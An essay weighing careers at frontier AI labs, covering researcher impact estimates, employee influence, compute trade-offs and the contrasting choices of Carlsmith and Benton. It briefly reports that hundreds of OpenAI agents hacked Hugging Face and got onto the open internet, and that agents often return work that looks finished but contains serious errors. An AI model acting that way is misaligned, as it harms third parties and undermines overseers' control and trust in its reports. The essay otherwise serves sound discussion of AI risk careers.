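Nobody knows when advanced AI will arrive. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks there is a substantial chance of superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, in 2027, but he thinks it is a mistake to treat that as the baseline. His *Quickly, There's No Time* rejects plans that need more time than that, as well as plans that fail if events take longer. Todd recommends planning five or ten years ahead, because a person may still be able to help after AGI arrives. He also thinks ten years of work in government could make a new graduate ten or a hundred times as influential, which may justify planning for slower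 progress. Established people have less to gain from further training and so have more reason to act now.

A job at a lab can also damage a person's career capital. According to 80,000 Hours, governments and independent evaluators may distrust a former employee who still owns shares in the company. Until May 2024, OpenAI financially pressured departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Several promising software engineers have asked me* adds that a researcher who helps a lab make an important alignment discovery may be legally unable to take it elsewhere.

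80,000 Hours is wary of anyone who justifies a harmful job by the good it will let them do later, because the same reasoning can excuse unethical behaviour. But it does not rule the argument out, since many useful plans carry some risk of harm.

### Influence from inside

Several respondents valued having people worried about AI risk inside the labs. One described employees as part of an organisation's conscience, and advised them to spend at least 95% of their time doing their job well and the rest asking questions and objecting when something seems wrong. People take criticism far more seriously when it comes from someone who performs well. Another respondent would take a capabilities job to lobby for safety only if the job was very senior. By that standard, lobbying for safety is little reason for a new recruit to join, and 80,000 Hours likewise advised against joining a company mainly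 to change it.

Todd doubts that most people can manage it even then. He said on the podcast that staff who disagree with their company's mission tend to last only a couple of years, and that almost everyone at OpenAI who was especially concerned about safety had left. Still, he would not want a top lab to have no staff who are especially concerned about safety. A few might make the easiest improvements, which could bring much of the benefit, and could raise the alarm if something went badly wrong.

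Events in 2026 strengthened the case that employees can influence AI companies from inside, mostly by acting together. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) uses internal messages to report on one such case. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that elite researchers led the pressure on their own companies, which fits the advice that seniority matters. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* attributes their power to the difficulty of replacing a dozen top researchers who threaten to leave. A junior engineer has no such power alone, but adds a little by joining the others.

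People who speak up can also lose their jobs, or at least fear that they will. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in autumn 2026 and later cited a breach of trust that it did not explain. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin thinks the reasons OpenAI first gave the researchers were probably pretexts.

### Drifting views

The respondent who would lobby only from a senior post thought the most important danger was that a person's views would drift. Someone might join a lab to learn, make friends there, come to admire the technology and end up believing that the risk is overblown, without ever hearing an argument that would have convinced them at the start. Another respondent had seen people at labs come to expect that alignment would be fairly easy, and suspected that this was partly due to wishful thinking and conformity.

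Colleagues can also make a person more worried. *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, warned that capabilities might soon outrun people's ability to understand or control AI. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By September, according to The Irish Times, some employees were urging top executives to pause. In *Where I stand on RSI*, Lambert (2026) argues that the labs and the San Francisco AI scene amplify every concern about AI, which leads people to exaggerate the danger.

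The worry behind the warning about complacency still holds, although the warning was too simple. If colleagues can push a person's views either way, agreement among them is weak evidence about the risk. People's behaviour may also drift even if their beliefs stay the same. For example, an employee could sign the statement asking the US government to support the development of tools for slowing AI down, then go back to training a larger model. Pay can have a similar effect, because many companies reward people for staying and some employees leave later than they think they should.

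The respondents suggested keeping friends who worry about AI risk, continuing to read about it and spending part of a career outside the labs. Todd also suggests having friends who are willing to be blunt, and promising them in writing, in advance, "if this happens, I will do that". Standards slip gradually, and a written promise makes this easier to notice.

### The charity's own verdict

80,000 Hours used the replies and two later surveys for its review of jobs at frontier labs, published in June 2023 and substantially rewritten in August 2024. As a rule of thumb, the review advises against work where a primary effect is to make transformative AI arrive sooner, while nobody knows how to build it safely. The rule covers most jobs at a frontier lab, including those outside research.

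The main exception is work aimed directly at reducing catastrophic risk, such as safety research, some governance work, designing a company's safety policies and protecting models from theft. Some of this work also speeds up AI, but the charity thinks the reduction in risk often outweighs that. Securing a powerful model is probably useful at any lab. The other exception is for people who have examined a company's leadership and structure and trust it enough to want it to succeed. Promoting a lab is useful only if the lab is a force for good. A responsible lab might set safety standards that others copy, warn the world about dangers in its own models or persuade governments to act.

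The charity's overall recommendation is "it's complicated", because two people at the same company can have opposite effects, and the same person might do well at one lab and badly at another. It tells applicants to judge companies more by actions that involve sacrifice than by statements. The 2024 version of its advice lists several reasons to doubt OpenAI, including the departure of senior safety staff who reportedly never received the computing power the company had publicly promised them.

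The review has a tie to the industry, which it discloses. Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded the charity's largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Critics have called the review's advice too permissive. Benjamin Hilton, who wrote the 2023 version, told one critic that a job at a lab, even outside safety, can be the best step for some readers.

In May 2026 Todd still called the choice complicated. He thought much of the disagreement comes from how likely people think a catastrophe is. Those who think alignment research is unlikely to succeed want an indefinite pause and see work at a lab as useless or harmful, while those who expect humanity to survive and want to improve the odds are much keener on lab jobs. He also warned people to question their motives if they conclude that the most helpful job is a well-paid one at a famous company.

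### Advice that events have overtaken

80,000 Hours' advice has become far more urgent. According to the 2024 review, labs might build very powerful AI within a few decades. In 2025 the charity narrowed its strategy to focus on AI, which it described as a bet that might not succeed. In *It's still up to us in 2027*, published in November 2026, Rodriguez warns that 2027 could be the last year in which most people can make a difference, and asks listeners to apply for several safety jobs before Christmas. Someone who needs three months to switch jobs would have nine useful months left in the year, and each month of delay would take away more than a tenth of that time.

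Advisers now give much more weight to influencing labs from inside. Rodriguez reports the view of Claire Zabel of Coefficient Giving that how people already at a lab use their voice may matter more than anything else they do there. Their voice counts only until AI can do their job. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* also tells lab employees that their influence may soon disappear. In October 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *Archive* (2026), Rob Wiblin advised them to move immediately if their project was no longer their best chance to delay AI that improves itself, or to make it safer. This advice is for people who already work at a lab, so it doesn't contradict the older warning against joining one in order to change it. But according to the newer advice, a recruit has much less time to become senior enough to be heard.

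Some of the technical guidance is out of date. The 2024 review described work done after a model's initial training as less likely to speed up transformative AI. Reasoning models get much of their ability from that stage, so an engineer can no longer assume that a post-training job is less likely to speed up AI. The bottleneck test still works if people apply it to whatever is limiting AI now, rather than to the respondent's example of training large models more cheaply.

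Secrecy also offers less protection than the respondents hoped. They wanted capabilities research kept private so that rivals could not build on it. Now that AI does part of a lab's research, an unpublished improvement can still help that lab build its next model sooner.

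## Capabilities research at a frontier lab

The earlier estimate of an hour and a half for one researcher's year counted about 6,000 NeurIPS authors equally. One respondent to 80,000 Hours thought that a few top people make much of the progress. These can both be right, because the estimate is an average and a few researchers could contribute far more than that.

### One researcher's effect on the date

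Many NeurIPS authors have nothing to do with frontier models, so it makes more sense to count capabilities researchers at frontier labs. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 3,000 of them and that progress speeds up by 0.4% when research labour grows by 1%. One more average researcher adds 1/3,000 to the labour, so a year of that person's work brings transformative AI forward by

8,766 hours × 0.4 / 3,000 = 1.17 hours

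or about 70 minutes. Someone with 50 times the average effect would bring it forward by about 58 hours. At the earlier exchange rate of about eight hours for each year of safety work, the average researcher cancels 0.15 of a safety worker's year, and the exceptional one cancels more than seven years.

Very few people can be that exceptional, because 60 of them would account for all the progress that 3,000 researchers make. If there are 30, they make half of that progress, and the other 2,970 researchers bring the date forward by only 35 minutes each. A 1% chance of being one of the 30 raises a recruit's expected effect back to 70 minutes.

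Replaceability also affects the two groups differently. The table uses the two fractions from earlier and assumes that exceptional researchers displace average ones and that everyone else displaces people like themselves.

| Researcher (illustrative) | Before replacement | If a newcomer adds 0.67 of a worker | If a newcomer adds 0.2 of a worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the 2,970 | 35 minutes | 24 minutes | 7 minutes |
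| Average of all 3,000 | 70 minutes | 47 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 50 times the average | 58 hours | 58 hours | 57.5 hours |

The average depends on headcount as much as on anything else in the calculation, and with 10,000 researchers it falls to 21 minutes. The 1,171 lab employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* give a sense of scale, although not all of them do research and many of their colleagues did not sign. The labs have better figures. METR's investigators saw Anthropic's headcount and its record of which staff were responsible for which progress, according to a list quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Because Anthropic redacted some of the information, outsiders must still guess how concentrated the progress is.

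Pay offers a rough check on the figure of 50. The New York Times reported in 2025 that Meta had offered a 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years. If an ordinary researcher costs $1 million a year, Meta valued this one at about 60 times as much. But a company may pay that much partly to take a researcher and their knowledge from a rival, and a researcher who changes labs adds less to overall AI progress than to the new employer's. The offer is good evidence that companies see enormous differences between researchers, but weaker evidence that 50 is the right number.

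### People and computing power

The figure of 0.4 is harder to check. A researcher needs chips to test a new idea, and colleagues want the same chips. If chips are scarce enough, an extra researcher adds almost nothing to the lab's progress.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily labs can substitute people for chips. They used data on staff numbers, wages, compute and compute prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 27 company-years between 2014 and 2024, to estimate the elasticity of substitution, σ. This is the percentage by which a lab raises its compute per worker when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. If σ is above 1, people and compute are substitutes, and people can make up for missing chips by choosing and designing experiments better. If σ is below 1, they are complements,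 and extra people soon lack the compute to test their ideas.

Two versions of the model produced opposite results. The first measures research compute as raw computing power, and its estimate of σ was 2.58. Compute had become far cheaper relative to labour, and labs had bought much more of it per worker. The second version counts how many experiments a lab can run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models grew so fast that the cost of each experiment rose faster than wages, and the estimate of σ was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

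Neither estimate is firm. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every lab always spent one dollar on research compute for every three on training, the ratio a news outlet reported for OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this means assuming that the number of frontier experiments a lab could run never changed. Their staff counts also include people in operations and product jobs. When they calculated compute prices another way, the first estimate dropped below the dividing line, to 0.89.

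The disagreement matters most when many people move at once. This illustration again starts with 3,000 researchers and a labour effect of 0.4. It shows how much the arrival date changes for each year the workforce stays larger or smaller.

| Change in the workforce | If σ is 2.58 | If σ is close to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 more researchers | 47 days sooner | Almost no change |
| 1,000 fewer researchers | 51 days later | 122 days later |

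If people and chips are complements, one person has less reason to worry about joining a lab, because new recruits have to share the same chips and so do little harm. Collective refusal would be more powerful, because a mass walkout would leave chips idle and slow AI a lot.

The value of σ matters less for one person. A lab that divides its research budget well gets as much progress from the last dollar it spends on people as from the last dollar it spends on chips. The effect of 1% more labour then equals the share of the budget spent on people, so 0.4 means that the lab spends 40% of its research budget on people.

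A survey of OpenAI's staff fits this figure surprisingly well. For *Research acceleration*, a report published in November 2026, the company asked staff what they would give up to keep their AI coding agents for three months. The median answers, to separate questions, were 30% of their team's compute and 40% of its headcount. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (iXBT, 2026) reports that the survey covered 101 people. If both losses would reduce research output equally, and output is proportional to labour to the power b times compute to the power 1 − b, then 0.6^b = 0.7^(1 − b), so b is about 0.41.

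The questions were hypothetical and concerned a team's research. AI also improves because labs train larger models, which the b of 0.41 leaves out. By the earlier estimates, 34% to 62% of progress comes from using compute more efficiently. Multiplying 0.41 by those shares reduces the average researcher's 70 minutes to between about 25 and 45 minutes.

Anthropic's recent progress suggests a higher range. If AI accounts for 80% of the doubling in pace that METR estimated, AI alone raised the pace about 1.8 times. If AI's help counts as extra labour, the effect of each additional 1% of labour depends on how much labour AI added. Staff with access to Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* If they were right, 1% more labour raises the pace by only 0.24%.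 But according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and individual productivity gains differ from the gain for the whole company.

Kwa, who works at METR, gives a much lower figure in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, concluding that coding agents alone probably make individual researchers more than twice as productive, though some colleagues disagree. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. If coding once took half of a researcher's time, and each piece of code required a fixed amount of other work, even instant coding could only double the amount of code. An eightfold rise therefore means either that researchers can use extra code in place of other work, or that much of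 the extra code is worth little. If AI had only doubled the labour, 1% more labour would raise the pace by 0.85%.

With these two values, a year of work by an average researcher brings transformative AI forward by about 40 minutes or two and a half hours. All the estimates together cover a sixfold range, from 25 minutes to two and a half hours. Researchers may differ from one another fifty-fold, so people considering such a job can learn more from assessing their own ability honestly than from the argument about chips.

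### Research that agents complete unaided

In March 2026, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 23% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. By October they completed 46%, and their success rate on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the improvement may come from researchers handing over different tasks. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 72% of technical questions, but only 35% of tasks that involved launching training runs. Their success rate was 29% for building the environments in which models train and are tested, and 25% for writing the software that runs finished models.

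The amount of work that agents do grew even faster. In May, each researcher's agents did half an eight-hour day of work per calendar day. By October, they did 5.7 eight-hour days of work per calendar day, according to iXBT. At list prices, the median researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that experimental tools that used to take several days to test can now be tested in one, though agents often return work that looks finished but contains serious mistakes.

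People still came up with nearly all the main ideas. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026), OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every core idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they worked out some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one researcher credited it with key insights. Another had the main idea but could not get it to work well until Codex suggested a change. Post-training researchers credited people with every idea they named for both models.

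Automation can make an individual researcher matter more or less, depending on how AI agents improve. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks that complement one another, some of which only humans can do. Agents can become cheaper and faster at the tasks they already do, which makes each researcher more valuable because human work is then scarce. They can also learn tasks that only humans could do before, which makes researchers less necessary.

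A simple version of this model shows how large the two effects can be. Let α be the fraction of tasks that agents can do, C the amount of work agents supply and H the amount humans supply. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, the human share of the effect of research labour is

((1 − α)² / H) / (α² / C + (1 − α)² / H)

The last column below multiplies this share by 70 minutes.

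| Tasks agents can do (illustrative) | Agent work per unit of human work | Human share | Average researcher's year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% | 70 minutes |
| 50% | 1 | 50% | 35 minutes |
| 50% | 10 | 91% | 64 minutes |
| 90% | 10 | 11% | 8 minutes |

Between May and October, the work OpenAI's agents did per researcher rose 11-fold, which makes people more important, but the agents also learned to complete tasks that had needed a person. For now, automation probably increases the effect of researchers who are good at deciding what to try, and reduces the effect of those who mainly write code or watch over experiments. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. OpenAI wrote in its first *Research acceleration* report (September 2026) that the tasks hardest to automate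 will take up more of researchers' time and become the important bottlenecks. One OpenAI researcher had no confidence that people would stay better than AI at choosing ideas for long.

If AI learns to do all of the research, one person will have almost no effect on the date. Todd imagines each company running 10 million AI researchers, and adding one human to them would bring the date forward by just over a second a year. Nearly all of a researcher's effect therefore comes from work done before that point.

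The time saved now may also shrink before transformative AI arrives. If progress later runs twice as fast because factories produce more chips each year, work that saves 70 minutes at today's pace will save only 35. But if progress speeds up because better models do the research, those models also arrive 70 minutes earlier, so the full 70 minutes are kept. METR estimates that most of Anthropic's speed-up comes from AI, which points towards the second case.

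### Which team speeds up AI most

80,000 Hours thought in 2024 that people who scale up models, by training larger ones with more compute and data, probably speed up transformative AI the most. It thought work on better designs, algorithms and data might also contribute a lot. It ranked post-training work, such as fine-tuning and building applications, lower, because the next generation of models would depend more on scale, data and algorithms. But it noted that post-training makes better products, which bring in money for faster research.

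Labs were already starting to rely more heavily on reinforcement learning in post-training when this advice appeared. The speed-up in Epoch AI's capabilities index came at about the same time, and progress on another benchmark, which measures how long a task AI can complete, sped up by 40% in October 2024.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* fitted different curves to four measures of capability. On three of them, the best overall fit was one straight line for ordinary models and a separate one for reasoning models. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. In the same few months, labs also began giving models more compute for each answer, so reinforcement learning may explain only part of the improvement. The evidence is still strong enough to reject a ranking that puts post-training last.

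Some of that gain may have been a one-off. Labs had spent so little on reinforcement learning that they could multiply that spending many times without greatly raising the total cost. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the measure of task length, predicted that progress would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable part of compute spending. Anthropic's pace had not slowed by October 2026. METR found no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in this.

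Pretraining has sped up again at OpenAI. The teams that run large-scale pretraining and reinforcement learning now probably rank highest for speeding up AI, with the people who supply their data and training environments close behind. Agents are still poor at building those environments, so the engineers who do it are harder to replace than their job titles suggest. Engineers who make models run faster used to help mainly customers, but they now matter more to research because a lab's own agents run on the same kinds of systems. People who adapt finished models to one customer's needs still rank near the bottom.

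Applicants need to look at the team as well as the company. One respondent to 80,000 Hours warned that some organisations that talk a lot about safety have large teams speeding up capabilities, while some that safety advocates often criticise have teams that genuinely care about alignment.

### The case for taking the job

An ordinary researcher can justify a capabilities job as a way to build career capital much more easily than an exceptional one can. Two years of capabilities work by an average researcher cancel about 0.3 years of safety work. If the researcher then moves to safety and is 10% more productive there for three years, that makes up for the harm, but not for the two years they could have spent on safety from the start. For a researcher with 50 times the average effect, two years cancel about 15 years of safety work, more than any plausible gain in skill could make up for. Many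 people find out which kind of researcher they are only by doing the job.

Others take the job because they want a particular lab to stay ahead and set an example. In 2023 Anthropic adopted a responsible scaling policy, which ties its safety measures to how dangerous its models become. 80,000 Hours thinks the policy influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which created similar policies within a year. A careful company that moves quickly might also keep less careful ones from entering the field.

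One Anthropic employee said in an online discussion that they work on capabilities there because they believe it reduces the risk of an existential catastrophe on balance, though they see around a 25% chance that it is a terrible mistake and immensely harmful. They also thought capabilities work at other labs was probably quite bad for the world.

Those odds favour the job only if the harm in the bad case is less than three times the benefit in the good case, since 0.75 × benefit must exceed 0.25 × harm. The employee gave no figure for either. One ordinary researcher cannot do immense harm in 70 minutes a year, so the 25% makes more sense as a doubt about Anthropic's strategy of building frontier models to make AI safer. If the strategy is wrong, everyone who joined the company because of it has made the same mistake, and their small contributions to the harm add up.

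A respondent to the 80,000 Hours survey called people who speed up the supposedly safer labs "extremely irresponsible". Rivals can copy what a careful lab discovers, or spend more to catch up with it. Anthropic tries to limit the copying. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), its cofounder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's report, partly on the grounds that the details could show other developers how to go faster. But secrecy can't stop rivals from seeing how good a released model is and racing to match it.

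Some capabilities work does less harm than the rest. The respondent who proposed the bottleneck test thought that making a model more useful, without improving its understanding of the world, could reduce the danger, because people could use the model for alignment research or to compete with AI systems that do not do what anyone intended. An employee who can choose between projects could look for this kind of work, although useful products also earn the money that pays for larger models.

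### Whether "someone else would do it" is an excuse

In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams described George, a chemist with a young family who badly needs work. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George objects to such weapons, but the colleague answers that the research will go on anyway and that the next candidate, who has no such scruples, will probably pursue it more eagerly.

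Williams thought that utilitarians, who judge an act by its consequences, would have to tell George to take the job. He objected that this treats George's deepest commitments as one more item to weigh. Williams believed that each person has a special responsibility for their own actions, beyond any responsibility for what others do.

William MacAskill, a cofounder of 80,000 Hours, reasoned more like the older colleague in his 2014 paper *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*. He argued that many people can do more good by earning a high salary and donating much of it than by working for a charity, even if the career is morally controversial. His reason was that if they turned the job down, someone else would probably take it and would probably donate less. The argument depends on the donations, so it does not justify the work of a capabilities researcher who keeps the money.

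Even by consequences alone, George's situation is unusual. There is only one post, so if he takes it he keeps out exactly one person, who would have done more harm. At a growing lab, a recruit displaces less than one whole person. Let p be how much the recruit speeds up the research, q how much each displaced person would have done, and f the fraction of a worker that one more willing applicant adds. The recruit slows the research down only if

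p < (1 − f) × q

For George, f is 0, so he only has to be less eager than the other candidate. If f is 0.2, the recruit has to do less than 80% as much work as each person displaced. If f is 0.67, the recruit has to do less than a third as much, and few labs would keep such an employee for long. Even the 80% limit is hard to stay under, because the person who gets the offer is usually better than the runner-up.

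The excuse is partly true, because others will use the chips that an absent researcher would have used. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted the use of its Astra model for security reasons. The following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59.2%. OpenAI found that increased use by other models offset about 85% of the fall. If someone refuses a job at a lab, the researchers there would likewise probably use the chips for something else, perhaps less well.

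80,000 Hours argues that, under common-sense morality, people have a strong reason not to do harmful work themselves, even if it would get done without them. This is close to Williams's position. On this view, a person is responsible for the full 70 minutes, rather than the 14 or 47 that remain after allowing for replacement.

The Anthropic employee who saw a 25% chance of a terrible mistake argued that most people at AI labs don't violate any moral principle by choosing their jobs, because they don't believe the work is harmful. A critic replied that people who help build a doomsday machine bear some responsibility even if they didn't know what it was. The employee conceded that ignoring the arguments about the danger can be a serious moral failing, though a common one. People who already believe capabilities research is harmful can't claim ignorance, so they have to justify taking the job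 by the good they expect to do in it.

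## Safety research inside a frontier lab, or outside it

Safety researchers at a frontier lab work with the same models and colleagues as capabilities researchers, but try to make the models safer. The job seems to offer most of the benefits of a capabilities job without the harm, though it may still speed up AI, a side effect that people in the field call a capabilities externality. How good a choice the job is depends on the size of that side effect, what the company gains from having a safety team, and what the researcher could do elsewhere.

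Joe Carlsmith and Joe Benton both knew these arguments well but made opposite decisions, which they explained publicly. Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025. Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR, the nonprofit evaluator that later estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

### Why Carlsmith joined

Carlsmith thinks the technology that Anthropic and its rivals are building has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future. He believes no company has an adequate plan for superintelligence, and the best plan he knows of is to get lucky or have weaker AI systems solve the problem in time. In his view, medical and economic benefits don't justify the risk, so a company's only defense for building superintelligence is that someone else would build it anyway.

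He still concluded that he should take the job, by roughly these steps:

1. A frontier lab can do useful things that outsiders can't do as well, such as studying the most capable models, publishing evidence of alarming behaviour and supporting regulation with an insider's authority. Anthropic is unusually likely to do them.
2. These benefits probably outweigh Anthropic's part in speeding up AI and intensifying the race.
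3. Even if they don't, one person's job there can still do good.
4. Restraining AI development is extremely important, but it mostly buys time, and somebody has to use that time to learn how to make AI safe.
5. Carlsmith's background in philosophy suits him to one job in particular, which is helping to write the document that describes how Claude should behave.

The second step is the least certain, as Carlsmith admits. He feels worse when he imagines the AI industry without Anthropic, but a fair comparison has to include what all its staff would be doing instead. He also distrusts any argument that relies on Anthropic to do the right thing when doing so would cripple its business. The third step makes the argument less dependent on the second. He needs the safety work, influence and other benefits of his own job to outweigh the harm from the acceleration he himself causes, whatever the company's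 net effect.

One objection to the fifth step is that most of the risk of extinction may come from AI systems that disobey their instructions, in which case better instructions won't help much. Carlsmith has some sympathy for this objection, but he replies that an AI could also cause a catastrophe while following badly written instructions, that the document's content may affect how well a model can be trained to obey it, and that the content matters for other dangers, such as people using AI to seize power.

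One reader thought the essay fully justified not working at Anthropic, and suggested that Carlsmith could do more as a lobbyist or diplomat for an international treaty. Carlsmith kept his reasoning about his alternatives private, so outsiders can judge his reasons for thinking the job does good, but not how he compared it with those alternatives, which matters most to whether he chose well.

### Why Benton left

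The Tribune's *Another AI Researcher quits, claims companies racing to build machines* (2026) reports that Benton had managed Anthropic's scalable oversight team. Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems on tasks that people find hard to check.

Benton (2026) writes in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that companies are racing to build AI that improves itself, and that within a couple of years there may be AI agents smarter than any living person, with drives their overseers don't share. In Benton's account, companies lose so much by falling behind that competition pushes all of them to spend too little on safety. In summer 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Benton thinks Anthropic has avoided an incident as severe partly through luck.

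He would count it as a win if AI progress continued at today's pace, since the companies are trying to go much faster. He is optimistic that people can build the technical tools for controlling the pace. But companies that agreed to restrain themselves could break competition law, and politicians lack the will to act. Benton doubts they will find it while nobody outside the companies can see what is happening at the frontier. The public learned of the Hugging Face attack only because the agents got out onto the open internet. If a company lost control of its systems within its own network, outsiders might never find out.

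Benton therefore wanted to show that independent checks are possible. He hopes these checks will give companies a reason to compete less on speed. He also wants companies to report safety incidents and near-misses, disclose their progress towards self-improving AI and meet minimum safety standards. He doesn't expect METR to achieve all this alone.

### What they disagree about

Carlsmith and Benton see the danger as about equally large. Both want some way to restrain AI development and think competition leads companies to take risks that a sensible world would forbid. Carlsmith names Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic safety researcher, as someone who seems right to work there. Hubinger was Benton's manager and has said publicly that he sees more than a 10% chance that AI kills everyone.

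Their main factual disagreement is about how much competition weakens a company's good intentions. Carlsmith expected Anthropic to do enough good to outweigh its part in the race, while Benton, who had seen the company from inside, wrote that competition makes every frontier company underinvest in safety. Benton also had almost another year of evidence, including the summer's incidents. Outsiders can't easily check how much a company invests in safety, which is part of his complaint.

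Carlsmith and Benton's larger disagreement is about what is scarcest. Carlsmith gives a lot of weight to knowledge of how to make AI safe, which is often best gained in a lab. Benton gives more weight to outsiders' knowledge of what labs are doing, which a lab's own staff can't supply independently. Both may be right, because one more person can be useful in either place. Benton describes his former colleagues at Anthropic as trapped between carrying on with something that may do enormous harm and giving up their places to less conscientious people. He doesn't say that they should leave or that safety research there does harm.

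Both also had options that most safety researchers don't have. Only Anthropic can employ someone to help write Claude's constitution, and METR could use Benton's knowledge of how a lab works.

### What a lab gives a safety researcher

Some safety research is hard to do outside a frontier lab. Researchers may need to test a model before its release, examine the safeguards around it, or deliberately train a large model to misbehave and see whether their methods detect it. This work takes computing power, engineers and access to models that the public can't use. Lab staff also work with many skilled colleagues and see how companies make decisions.

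Their results can also reach a finished model sooner. An outside researcher depends on somebody at the lab reading the work, believing it and persuading the right manager to use it. Inside the lab, a manager is responsible for getting the research used. If transformative AI is only a few years away, outside research may arrive too late to be used.

Labs can fail to provide the resources they promise. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that OpenAI had promised 20% of its computing power to its superalignment team, which worked on preventing long-term disasters from advanced AI. When the team's co-leader Jan Leike quit in May 2024, he said it had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who ran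 the company, replied that they were willing to delay releases until models met their safety standards. By then OpenAI had disbanded the team and was spreading its work across the company.

New recruits also have little say in what they study, and mostly speed up projects that senior researchers have already chosen. Many of the best ideas began outside the labs. For example, the nonprofit Redwood Research pioneered AI control, which aims to stop AI systems from doing serious damage even if they are trying to, and labs later took it up. A researcher with an original idea may do better outside a lab, at least until testing the idea requires a frontier model.

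### What it costs in freedom and money

Carlsmith settled what he could say in public before he joined Anthropic. The company must approve what he writes about his work there. He can write freely about everything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself and tells the communications staff what he is planning. He said that losing this freedom would be a strong reason to leave. He has since been able to publish *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, which covers an awkward subject for an AI company and states that he works at Anthropic. An established writer can negotiate such terms more easily than a new graduate.

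OpenAI's dismissal of three safety staff in autumn 2026 shows the danger of working closely with outsiders. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Tomek Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research when they investigated the Hugging Face attack. He said OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR. Mikita Balesni said the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. Jasmine Wang said OpenAI fired her for opening an executive's email that it had given her access to.

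OpenAI said that all three had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once and that it doesn't fire people for raising concerns. Nobody outside the company can tell which account is right. Whichever is right, other staff can't tell which conversations with an evaluator are safe. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes Balesni as saying that former colleagues were afraid to speak.

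Labs also pay staff partly in shares, which gives safety researchers a financial interest in the company's success. In the discussion of Carlsmith's essay, one reader asked why a researcher whose work might show that a model is unsafe to release should stand to lose a fortune by saying so. Carlsmith agreed that this was a real conflict of interest. He decided to accept the shares for now, partly to donate money and partly for his own security and his family, and said he might give them up later.

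An Anthropic employee answered that their shares hardly affected their decisions, and that they worried more about being swayed by friends, status and the wish to stay on good terms with colleagues. Another reader replied that people don't notice everything that sways them. One argument for holding shares is that an employee who urges caution may persuade colleagues more easily if caution would cost that employee money too. Holding shares doesn't help persuade the public, who often assume that a company's warnings are advertising. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher at OpenAI, said he gave up his equity when he left in 2024 so that he could criticise the company.

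### Safety teams as cover for companies

Some critics think technical safety research at the leading labs does more harm than good, even if the researchers are sincere. They argue that a visible safety team helps a company recruit idealistic engineers, reassure politicians and win customers. The research itself can make products easier to sell. Managers can also move safety staff to commercial work when competition increases. One critic adds that models are becoming so complex, and have so many connections to the outside world, that safety researchers can never catch up with the engineers who make them larger.

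Another participant in that discussion asked the critic whether it would be better if nobody at the labs worked on safety, or if they spent less of their budgets on it. The critic was willing to support staff who restricted the models' uses and users, as engineers do with other dangerous machines. But the critic would rather see a lab openly admit that it was racing ahead than hire people for nearly ceremonial safety roles.

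The other participant thought that even a ceremonial job might be worth doing. The researcher would know what was going on inside the company, could keep colleagues aware of the danger, and would already be in place if the company's priorities changed. They could also record their objections or expose reckless behaviour. The critic would accept some of this if employees really did expose bad practices, but saw little sign that they would.

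Zvi Mowshowitz, who strongly opposes taking capabilities jobs at these labs, told 80,000 Hours that a safety job at one can be very reasonable. He advises applicants to check first that the team does real safety work and that the work will not end up as capabilities research.

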